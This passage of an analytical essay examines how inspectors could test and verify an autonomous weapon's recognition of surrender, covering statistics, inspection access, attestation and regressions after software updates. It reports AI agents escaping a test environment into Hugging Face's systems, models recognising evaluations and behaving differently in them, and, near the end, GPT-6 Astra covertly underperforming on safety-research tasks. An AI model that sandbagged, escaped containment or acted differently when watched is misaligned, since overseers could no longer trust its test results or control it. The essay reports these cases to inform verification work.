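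Even a few million miles of driving can reveal little about rare events. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had had no crashes with serious injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Cars only as safe as that driver would have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes.

### Few fighters among many civilians

The surrender trials begin with a person known to be an enemy fighter. On patrol, the robot would first have to find the fighters in a crowd, where high accuracy can be misleading because most people in a town are not fighters.

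Suppose 1,000 people pass the robot, 20 combatants and 980 civilians, and its classifier is right 99% of the time about each group. On average it flags 19.8 combatants and 9.8 civilians, so about 10 of the 30 people it flags are civilians.

A trial with 500 combatants and 500 civilians would give the same 99% accuracy, but only one in 100 of the people flagged would be a civilian. In a quieter district with two combatants among 1,000 people, the same classifier would flag about two combatants and ten civilians. Inspectors should report the classifier's error rate on civilians separately and work out what it would mean where the owner intends to use the robot. To keep civilians to about one in 20 of the people flagged in the original crowd, the classifier could wrongly flag only one civilian in 1,000. Showing that would take another 3,000 error-free trials in every combination, this time with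 civilians.

Before attacking, the robot could check each person its classifier flags with a separate weapon detector. If the detector were also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent of the classifier's, the two together would wrongly flag about one civilian in 10,000. But the mistakes may well coincide. A pipe carried by a plumber, for example, may lead the classifier to label him a fighter and the detector to label him armed. Inspectors would therefore have to test the two checks together, on people who are likely to confuse both.

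### Trials that resemble one another

The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, which are hard to arrange on a test range. Suppose 30 volunteers each surrender 100 times. If the robot's response depends almost entirely on who is surrendering and how he raises his arms, the inspectors have effectively run 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 10%. More repetitions with the same volunteers would hardly lower it.

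Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated how such doubts affect an assessor's confidence. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor treats the tests as independent, each test without a failure adds confidence. If the assessor suspects that failures and successes come in clusters, the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs rises at first, then falls as tests without a failure continue.

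Confidence can fall after a very long run without failures because an unreliable system would produce the same results as a reliable one if the tests were too easy or the scoring missed failures. More of the same tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. Salako and Zhao found cases in which, for the same reason, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none, although each failure also makes much more testing necessary.

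Salako and Zhao's method is pessimistic by design, but inspectors could remove some of the doubt by checking the scoring. For example, they could secretly load a software version that they know will fire at people who surrender with one hand, and see whether the test range records the failures. Checking that the trials are hard enough is more difficult, because the method requires each test case to turn up as often as it would in real use. Nobody keeps statistics on how fighters surrender, so inspectors would be guessing how many come out at night, in groups, wounded or carrying a white cloth.

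Testing would miss some rare situations even if those guesses were good. Suppose one surrender in 5,000 involves something that always makes the robot fail, such as a man on crutches. A set of 3,000 random trials has a 55% chance of including no such surrender. The robot could be within its limit and still shoot every man on crutches who tried to surrender.

### Recognition outside the test conditions

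A list of 40 combinations leaves out snow, floodwater, burning buildings and any other condition nobody thought to include. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) describes the range of scenarios that AI-enabled weapons might need testing in as immense, if not infinite. The 3/n bound applies only to conditions in the trial, and recognition software has been recorded doing badly when conditions changed.

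Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a US Air Force general's 2021 account of an experimental targeting program. The program had performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time. The 90% was the program's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, made while it was mostly wrong, though people often retell it as the measured accuracy before the drop.

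If the certainty that the ethical governor requires comes from the recognition software, as it would in most designs, a threshold of 80% would have let this program's mistakes through. Inspectors should therefore compare the software's reported certainty with its actual accuracy in each condition, which would take far fewer trials than bounding the rate of a rare failure.

The best-known case of people deliberately defeating a detector is a DARPA test. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army officer. Engineers gathered training data by having Marines walk around in front of the detector for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in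 front of him.

Eight attempts were enough, even without a comparison group, to show that the detector could not cope with people trying to fool it. Showing that a detector can cope takes thousands of attempts. Inspectors with a limited budget should therefore spend part of it on people who try to make the robot fail, in addition to random trials. One failure found this way is weak evidence of how often the robot will fail, but it identifies a weakness that random trials might miss.

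The enemy has an incentive to fake surrender. Fighters who learn that the robot doesn't fire at people with raised hands could raise their hands to get close and then attack. The law of war forbids this, but fighters have done it to human soldiers. The owner might respond by changing the software to require more evidence of surrender, which would endanger people who were surrendering sincerely.

Both American cases are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. Scharre said that the Marines' success did not indicate what the technology could do in 2023. More recent public figures come with less detail about how they were obtained. Air Force Times reported in spring 2026 that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84%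 of the time. Those numbers come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The Air Force Times article also quotes Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate rather than a test result, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate what its products can do. His company leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

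Neither source reports how often the software mistakes a civilian for a target, which is the figure that matters most for moral discrimination. Missing a tank under a camouflage net harms no civilian, and overall accuracy does not isolate the errors that would. Other recent American results concern a different task, writing attack plans. In a 2025 Air Force trial, AI-written plans sometimes called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. No armed force appears to have published how often a robot recognises surrender.

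### Simulated surrenders

A simulator could run 120,000 surrenders quickly and include scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a man surrendering from a burning house. But it would measure how the software responds to artificial images. If real smoke scatters light differently, or real fighters stumble in ways the animators left out, the failure rate in the simulator may differ from the rate in the town. The risk is greater when engineers have also trained the software on artificial images, because the test would miss any flaw common to the training and test images. Military developers increasingly train software this way because pictures of enemy missiles are scarce, according to Defense One.

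Regan and Davidovic think simulated test data are a problem when the risks of using a weapon are especially high, and prefer data from actual conditions. That seems right for the final pass mark, because proving that a simulator gives the correct rate for failures as rare as 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of real trials, removing most of the saving from simulation.

Inspectors could still check a simulator with less testing by staging a few hundred surrenders on the range and recreating each one in the simulator. For each pair of runs, they would compare the distance at which the software detected the person, the certainty it assigned to the surrender and the time it took to hold fire. These comparisons provide information even when the robot passes both runs. Large differences would discredit the simulator, while close agreement would support using it for similar scenes, but not for scenes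 with burning houses if the range had none.

Simulation is most useful for finding failures. Software can search millions of variations in clothing, posture and light for those in which the robot fires. Inspectors can then stage the worst of these with volunteers and a disabled gun. If the robot also fails in the staged test, that confirms the failure regardless of how realistic the simulator was.

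### Would soldiers pass?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a robot should face a test that no soldier has taken. Soldiers get some lessons in the law and a number of exercises before going to war, but armies don't put them through 3,000 staged surrenders or calculate an upper bound on the rate at which they will shoot prisoners. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* adds that human combatants are also opaque, yet can be highly reliable.

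This is a good argument against banning every robot whose reliability is uncertain, but a weaker one against testing, because armies have other grounds for trusting soldiers. They have long experience of how people's abilities carry over from one situation to another. Someone who recognises raised hands on a sunny parade ground will usually recognise them from another angle or at dusk, if he can see them. The Air Force program shows that software can fail to do this. Commanders can also question a soldier after a doubtful shooting and put him on trial, which gives him a reason to be careful.

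The lack of data on soldiers also makes it harder to claim that robots are better. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot one surrendering person in 1,000 and the robot is 20% better. By RAND's formula, showing this would take about 124,000 encounters in a single combination, even if inspectors knew the soldiers' rate exactly. Showing that a robot was ten times better would take far fewer, but inspectors would still need the soldiers' rate for comparison.

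*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects a direct comparison between machine and soldier because an autonomous weapon's reliability depends on where it operates and on the people who maintain it and choose its missions. Similarly, a rifle jams more often in a desert than in a temperate forest, and a well-trained marine will keep it working where a novice will not. The fair comparison would be between a unit using the robot and a similar unit with ordinary weapons. This is closer to what commanders need to know, but it gives inspectors more to test, since a result obtained with the manufacturer's best technicians might not hold for a tired crew in the town.

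Regan and Davidovic also want weapons compared with the human alternative, and recommend fielding them gradually, starting with less risky tasks. Waymo's record shows how much evidence careful use can produce. But a taxi company can count its miles, and the police record many of its crashes. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies did not publish their mileage. To calculate a robot's error rate in a war, somebody would have to count every surrender it encountered, including those it failed to recognise, and the robot's owner might have the only complete record.

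## What inspectors could see, and whether the tested robot is the fielded one

The owner would also hold most of the other evidence, including the robot's source code and the results of the owner's own trials. Inspectors would have to negotiate for each part of it, and a military would have good reason to refuse, because anyone who learned which situations the robot misjudges would know how to fool it. Even with full access, inspectors would still need to know that the robots in the town run the software they tested.

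### Five levels of access

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sorts the access that auditors of civilian AI may have into three kinds. Black-box access lets them only query a system and observe its outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect its weights and intermediate computations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. Because a robot also moves and shoots, a weapons inspectorate could ask for five levels of access.

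At a minimum, a state could give inspectors the robot's specification, the state's test reports and perhaps its legal review. From these documents, inspectors would learn exactly what the state claims and whether its own trials could support the claim. Trials of 200 staged surrenders in daylight, for instance, cannot show that the robot fails no more than once in 1,000 surrenders at night. But inspectors would have to take the state's word for the results. The state would worry that an honest list of the conditions in which the robot fails would help an enemy plan an ambush.

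At a demonstration, inspectors would watch a real robot hold fire in scenes that the owner had chosen. They would learn that it can recognise a surrender in those scenes, but not how often it fails, since the owner can rehearse the easy scenes and leave out the hard ones. They might not even learn whether the software made the decision, because a robot operated remotely by someone in a nearby van can look exactly the same. Inspectors should therefore insist on blocking its radio links. The owner would reveal some performance data, such as how far away the robot notices people and how fast its gun turns.

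The 3,000-trial test needs a third level, at which inspectors write the scenarios and keep them secret until the trial. This is the first level that can produce a failure rate. After thousands of encounters, the inspectors would also know many of the robot's weaknesses, such as roughly how high a man must raise his hands before the robot stops treating him as a target. An enemy with that knowledge could fake a surrender with confidence. The treaty body could reduce this risk by recruiting inspectors from distant states and publishing only a pass or a fail, but it could not keep the inspectors themselves from learning the weaknesses.

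Inspectors could also query the software without using the robot or seeing the code. They would feed recorded or simulated sensor data into a computer under the owner's control and receive answers such as "person, surrendering, 93% certain". This would cost much less than staging encounters, but the answers can leak secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites earlier work in which people used only query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a copy. An enemy with a good copy of the robot's recognition software could test camouflage on it as often as it liked. The owner could reduce the risk by limiting the number of queries and leaving out the percentages.

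An owner who controls the computer could also falsify the answers. Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect one way of doing this, which is to answer a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers to be audited, then trained neural networks of various sizes to tell honest responses from substituted ones. Access to the classifiers' internal computations improved detection more than extra queries or a larger detector did, and the layers nearest the input helped most. This counts against relying on queries alone, though the result may not hold for a robot's vision software, which is far larger than these classifiers. The owner might also falsify the internal values, unless inspectors ran the software on a computer they trusted.

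The fifth level is the source code and learned weights. Inspectors could read the coded rules, check the certainty threshold and search systematically for images that make the robot fire wrongly. They could not read the robot's judgement the same way, because it lies in a very large set of numbers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that methods for translating such numbers into concepts people can understand are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors also could not be sure that the software had no hidden mode. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a program contains no autonomous option.

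Full access would also expose the most information. A hostile inspector could copy the weapon, design camouflage against it or look for security holes to hijack it. The state may also not have the right to show the software. Private suppliers increasingly write the software for American weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* describes, and they have their own trade secrets.

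Civilian experience suggests how hard the bargaining would be. After AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

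The right to run their own scenarios would probably be the most useful single concession inspectors could win. These trials would give them a failure rate without revealing how the software works. Access to the code would help inspectors choose better scenarios, but it could not replace the trials.

### Chemical plants and nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have had to check secret objects before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of a site, including a military one. The inspectors and the host state then negotiate what the inspectors may see, a procedure called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also let inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter instead of showing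 them all.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is irrelevant to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods and assess in their report how far the host cooperated.

Much of this would suit robots. Inspectors could pick robots at random from a depot, and an owner who refused to show the source code would have to offer something in its place, such as more trials. But other provisions assume that the evidence is physical. A chemical plant can log off its computers to protect secrets without hiding the chemicals, but a robot's computer is what inspectors have come to examine. The convention lets inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can drive the evidence away, but it doesn't let them search people on foot, who could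 carry out the robot's software on a memory card.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no challenge inspection has ever taken place, so nobody knows how well managed access would work with an unwilling host.

Britain and Norway worked on a harder case, confirming that a container holds material from a nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes their solution, an "information barrier". A detector measures gamma rays from the container. A sealed electronic unit then works out the ratio of two forms of plutonium and compares it with an agreed threshold. The unit displays only whether the sample passes, because the exact ratio may be secret. The partners tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved the calculations, and tested it again in 2014. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium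 in a laboratory, but they still called it a research tool.

A similar unit, a sealed computer, could test software. The owner would load the robot's program and weights into it, and the inspectors would load their secret scenarios. After running them, the computer would display only whether the number of wrongful attacks stayed within the limit. The inspectors would not see the weights or learn which scenarios the robot got wrong, and the owner could not tune the software to the scenarios. The test would have the weaknesses of any simulator, so inspectors would still need some trials on the range.

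Both sides would also have to trust the sealed computer. Britain and Norway designed theirs jointly for this reason, using standard commercial parts. They wrote its software twice to find out which version was easier to check, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions. Their program performs one agreed calculation. A computer able to run a modern weapon's software would be far more complicated, and so harder to check.

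A barrier also does not solve what experts on warhead inspection call the initialization problem, which is how to know that the item entering the check is what its owner says. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania" visiting the nuclear state of "Torland". Their hosts would not explain how the warhead containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether seals on them would hold. The inspectors also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement, and they left unsure how their observations fitted into the dismantling process.

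Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no equivalent of these independent physical measurements. If the owner loaded a more cautious program into the sealed computer than into its robots, the computer would correctly pass a program that the robots don't use.

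### The swap after the inspection

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, judged in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". Critics could call this conclusion convenient, since the commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann says governments have sometimes used supposed unverifiability as a pretext for avoiding arms control.

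Altmann, a leading supporter of a ban, largely agrees with the commission, which opposed one, that inspecting weapons in advance is difficult. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he writes that a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, and that armed forces would find an inspection of that software "much too intrusive". Even if they allowed an inspection and it found nothing wrong, they could upload modified software soon afterwards. He therefore proposes checking sealed records of attacks after the event. The difficulty is probably real, since he and the commission both see it despite disagreeing about a ban.

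But Altmann's argument concerns a state that denies having autonomous weapons. Inspectors would have to show that a forbidden ability is absent and stays absent, although a hidden program could restore it at any time. The owner of the tracked robot says that it is autonomous and has submitted a version for testing, so inspectors would need to check whether a robot in the town runs that version. Comparing two pieces of software for this purpose is much easier than proving that one of them hides nothing.

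The commission also asked the US defence and energy departments to develop technology that could assure other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing operational details. Several technical proposals have since appeared, mostly for agreements about civilian AI and data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible, but that more physical access could often replace them.

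Verification may lack political will more than it lacks technology. Uppsala University (2026) calculates that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice.

### Hashes, signatures and chips that report the version

The simplest way to compare two versions of the software is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the code. At the trial, inspectors would compute a hash from everything that affects the robot's decisions, including the program, learned weights, target data and settings. The treaty body would keep the hash, and the owner would keep the software. Months later, inspectors could visit a depot, compute the hash of another robot's software and check whether it matches.

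Leaving out the settings would be a serious mistake. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon. The level of certainty required before the tracked robot fires might also be just one number in a small file.

Altmann's statement that nobody can reconstruct the original information from a hash holds for a large file of unknown weights, but a short file is easier to guess. If a settings file contained only a certainty threshold in whole per cent, an inspector could hash all 100 possible files and see which one matched. The owner could prevent this by hashing the settings together with the weights or with a long secret random number.

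Inspectors cannot rely on a hash computed by the robot's own computer, because altered software can send back the hash of the version that passed. They could instead open the robot and read its memory with their own device, which is the kind of physical access Scher and Thiergart have in mind. The owner would then fear that the device was copying the software. A jointly built reader that displays only the hash could satisfy both sides, if the inspectors found every memory chip. Even then, a match would show only which software was on the robot on the day of the visit.

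Digital signatures could control what the robot runs between visits. The holder of a secret key signs each approved version, and the robot's start-up program loads only software with a valid signature. This stops outsiders from tampering, but an owner who holds the key can sign any version. The treaty body could hold a second key, and every new version would then need both signatures. That would give the inspectors a veto over wartime software repairs, which few armies would accept. The robot would also have to reject old versions even if their signatures were valid, or the owner could reinstall one that had since failed a test.

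Attestation, in which hardware reports which software version it is running, comes closest to answering Altmann's objection. A security chip computes a hash of each piece of software as the robot starts up. The inspectors send the chip a new random number, and it returns the hashes and the number, signed with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report. Many ordinary computers contain chips that can do this.

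Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more ambitious processor that would make verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do. They designed it mainly for data centres. They suggest that states might also use it to show that their drones require human approval or respect certain laws of war, but call this "still quite speculative". They leave open how to stop the owner from replacing the chip with an unrestricted one when war begins. The owner could also stop reporting, but its rivals would notice and might stop reporting too.

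A security chip can report what software its own computer is running, but not whether that computer controls the gun. An owner could leave the approved computer switched on and connect the trigger to a second one, so inspectors would have to trace the connections on sample robots and seal them. They would probably also have to collect the chips' reports at depots, because a robot that regularly transmitted its software version while deployed would give away its position.

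Using a cryptographic method, the owner could tie the evidence to individual decisions by proving mathematically that a particular hidden model had turned a particular input into a particular output. These proofs are currently slow to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2024 result in which one proof, for a language model with 13 billion weights, took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes). A robot's vision software would probably be much smaller, but it would have to analyse several images every second.

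### Trusting a chip that the inspected state built

All these reports depend on a chip that the inspected state may have designed and made. If its factory kept a copy of the secret key, the state could use any computer to sign a valid-looking report for a robot running different software. If the state bought the chip abroad instead, it would suspect a hidden weakness, with some reason, since there has been speculation that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

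Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design the chip together and justify every choice to one another. They also suggest that the states could watch the factory and take finished chips at random for testing and detailed imaging. If a state slipped 1,000 altered chips into production and inspectors examined one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip. That is useful against large-scale cheating in a mass market, but the chance would fall to 2% if a state needed altered chips for only 20 robots.

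Two rival blocs could also each supply a chip built to the same specification. Every output would have to pass through both chips, and the device would lock if their results differed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own chip. This might work in a data centre, but in a weapon it would let a rival's chip disable the robot in battle. A second chip that could only report differences to inspectors would be safer for the owner, but it would not prevent violations.

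Until states build such a chip, physical inspection is the more realistic option. Inspectors could use a simple, jointly built device to read the memory of randomly chosen robots. This device would be much easier to check than the computer inside a modern weapon.

### Robots tuned for the test

An owner could also cheat by sending a robot to the trial with cleaner lenses, a better camera or a more cautious certainty setting than the robots in the town. Comparing hashes would reveal the different setting but not the better camera. It would therefore be safer if inspectors chose the trial robots from units in service.

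Inspecting robots at random also limits how many unapproved ones an owner could hide. In a fleet of 200 robots, of which 20 ran a different version, inspectors would need to examine 27 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one robot had been altered, they would need to examine 190 to have the same chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore show that most of the fleet runs the tested version, but it gives little assurance about any individual robot.

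Warning time matters more for software than for chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Removing every trace of a nerve agent in that time would be difficult, but reloading the approved software onto 200 robots might take an afternoon. To inspect robots, inspectors would need either access within hours or a security chip in each robot that kept a permanent list of every software version the robot had started.

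A hash is no help if the tested software behaves one way in trials and another in the field. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars carried software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. A robot could recognise a trial by its location, the disabled gun or the lack of military radio traffic, and hold fire more readily. Inspectors could hide some of these clues by changing test sites and feeding the robot false position data and radio signals. Some AI models are also becoming what Goyal and colleagues call "eval-aware". They can recognise a test and may behave differently in it, even if nobody programmed them to.

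Robots that break down and fall into enemy hands would provide one check that the owner does not control. Kallenborn recommends investing in the forensic study of captured drones. Investigators can recover flight logs and video, and reconstruct how the hardware and software work. Encryption may prevent this, and military drones may destroy themselves before anyone can examine them. The owner could also accuse its enemies of planting the software, but a digital signature would make that hard to believe. If the software on a captured robot carried the owner's valid signature but did not match the tested hash, the owner would have to explain how its key was used to sign that version. The explanation might be innocent, such as a routine update.

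## What a software update does to an earlier test result

If a routine update explains the mismatch, the inspectors ran their 120,000 trials on software that the robots no longer use. Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, argues that each repaired error and each new feature can alter a weapon's behaviour enough to require another round of extensive testing. In his view, no military has the time and money to do this for weapons under continual upgrade, and nobody can re-test a weapon that is constantly learning. He raised the issue at a United Nations meeting in April 2016, in testimony titled *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, and set it out in 2017 in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in Communications of the ACM.

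There is strong evidence that updates change behaviour. Whether re-testing is affordable depends on how often a weapon changes and how much its owner claims it can do. The difficulty with learning weapons arises only if they learn while in use.

### How one change affects other decisions

Changes to ordinary code can do harm far from the lines that engineers edit. On 25 February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software converted its clock readings to seconds with a tiny rounding error, and after 100 hours of running the error had grown to a third of a second. The software tracked missiles by subtracting one time from another, so the error would have almost cancelled out if both times had contained it. But engineers had earlier written a more accurate conversion and inserted it in only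 some of the places that needed it, as the mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the battery looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

A short trial on a freshly started battery would not have revealed the fault. The tracked robot could have similar faults. Suppose engineers free some memory by storing two seconds of video instead of five. If the software identifies a surrender partly from footage of the rifle falling, it may now classify a man who dropped his rifle three seconds ago as an armed enemy.

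Retraining spreads a change more widely, because a neural network uses many of the same weights for all its decisions. If engineers retrain the robot's vision on pictures of snow, they also shift weights that help it recognise raised hands in summer. Even retraining on the same pictures changes some decisions. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Each classified 78.3% of a standard set of photographs correctly, but the two differed on 10.4% of the set.

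An update can also make software easier to fool without changing its answers to ordinary images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) deals with images that the old version classified correctly even after someone deliberately altered them, but that the new version classifies correctly only when they are unaltered. Inspectors who repeated only the tests with ordinary surrenders would miss this, so they would also have to bring back the people whose job was to make the robot fail.

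New target data can change decisions even if the code stays the same. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that AI in drones compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand. If enemy soldiers start wearing grey rain capes, the owner of the tracked robot may add pictures of the capes, and farmers in grey raincoats may then match those pictures. Developers also have more and more material for retraining. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine. Extra examples usually improve average accuracy. But according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), simply retraining on the old and new examples together also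 turns many right answers into wrong ones.

A new sensor can have the same effect as a software update, even if the software stays the same. The American targeting program went wrong on data from a different sensor without any update. A wider lens on the tracked robot would make a man's hands look smaller in the picture, and a recognition system trained on images where hands look larger might miss them.

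The effect of a changed threshold depends on which decision it governs. If the owner raises only the certainty that the robot needs before it attacks, the robot should hold fire in some cases where it used to shoot, and should not shoot in any new ones. The drawback is missed lawful targets. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in software that answers questions about images, where a model that engineers allow to abstain may do so on questions it used to answer correctly. Raising the certainty needed to record a surrender is much more dangerous, because moving that setting from 80% to 90% would make a target of everyone whose surrender scored between the two figures. The release notes might describe both changes as "stricter thresholds".

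### Fewer errors, but different ones

Developers usually judge an update by its average, which can hide new errors. Imagine that inspectors run two versions of the robot's software on the same 10,000 recorded encounters. The old version gets 500 wrong and the new one 400. This is one way to arrive at those totals:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
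| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 300 errors and introduced 200. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the errors were. Suppose the old version's 500 errors were 450 missed lawful targets and 50 wrongful attacks. If the update fixed 290 of the misses and 10 of the wrongful attacks, but introduced 140 new misses and 60 new wrongful attacks, the new version would make 400 errors, a fifth fewer than before, but 100 of them would be wrongful attacks, twice as many as before.

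Counting wrongful attacks separately would reveal the doubling, but the count can stay the same while the people at risk change. In 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to its remotely piloted drones. If an army learned that the tracked robot holds fire at people lying face down, it might similarly teach its soldiers to surrender that way. If the next version were better at recognising raised hands and worse at recognising people lying down, its overall failure rate might stay the same, but soldiers who followed their instructions would be in greater danger.

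Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Yan and colleagues compared many pairs of image classifiers and found negative flips in every pair. Replacing AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 still produced new errors on 3% of all the photographs. For language software, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that such errors were common across a standard set of tasks.

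More recent models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of language models with seven to nine billion weights. They made each model choose its most probable next word at every step, so random variation between runs could not explain the differences. These are four of their comparisons:

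| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | School mathematics | +9.2 points | 45 of 1,075 (4%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | +6.1 points | 17 of 86 (20%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple choice | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (25%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55%) |

The larger percentages probably overstate the problem for a weapon. The old Gemma model got fewer than a third of the multiple-choice questions right, so some of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, and losing those matters little. The Qwen result is more informative because the old version was already good at the task. The new version was clearly better overall but still got 45 questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly.

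Inspectors would save a lot of work if they could predict where an update had introduced errors. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new version's low confidence in its answers and large differences between the two versions' internal calculations, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. In three trials, they sent the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. Even with the better warning sign in each trial, this caught only 29% to 40% of the new errors, compared with the 10% expected from choosing questions at random, and missed most of them.

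Developers can also reduce new errors by training the new version to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, this cut new errors from 6.4% of the photographs to 2.4%, with almost no change in average accuracy.

These results limit what inspectors can carry over from an earlier trial. Let p be the upper bound on the old version's failure rate in one combination of conditions, and let f be the share of encounters in which the old version was right and the new one is wrong. The new version's failure rate is then at most p + f. Clean trials of the old version put p at 0.1% or less. If f were 5.2%, half the disagreement between the two identically trained classifiers, the upper bound for the new version would be about 5.3%.

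The tracked robot would probably have a much smaller f. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories is a hard test with many errors, while software that rarely fails cannot have many new failures. But this reasoning assumes the new version rarely fails, which is what the inspectors need to find out. To rely on the old result, they would need separate evidence that f is well below 1 in 1,000.

### Behaviour that the old tests did not cover

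Re-running the old trials on a new version would show whether it still passed them, but might not reveal a kind of failure that the update introduced and nobody had thought to test for.

OpenAI reported such a case in November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The company gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of matching programming tasks, presenting one of each pair as AI safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capabilities tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the code in each pair did the same thing and differed only in its names, comments and documentation.

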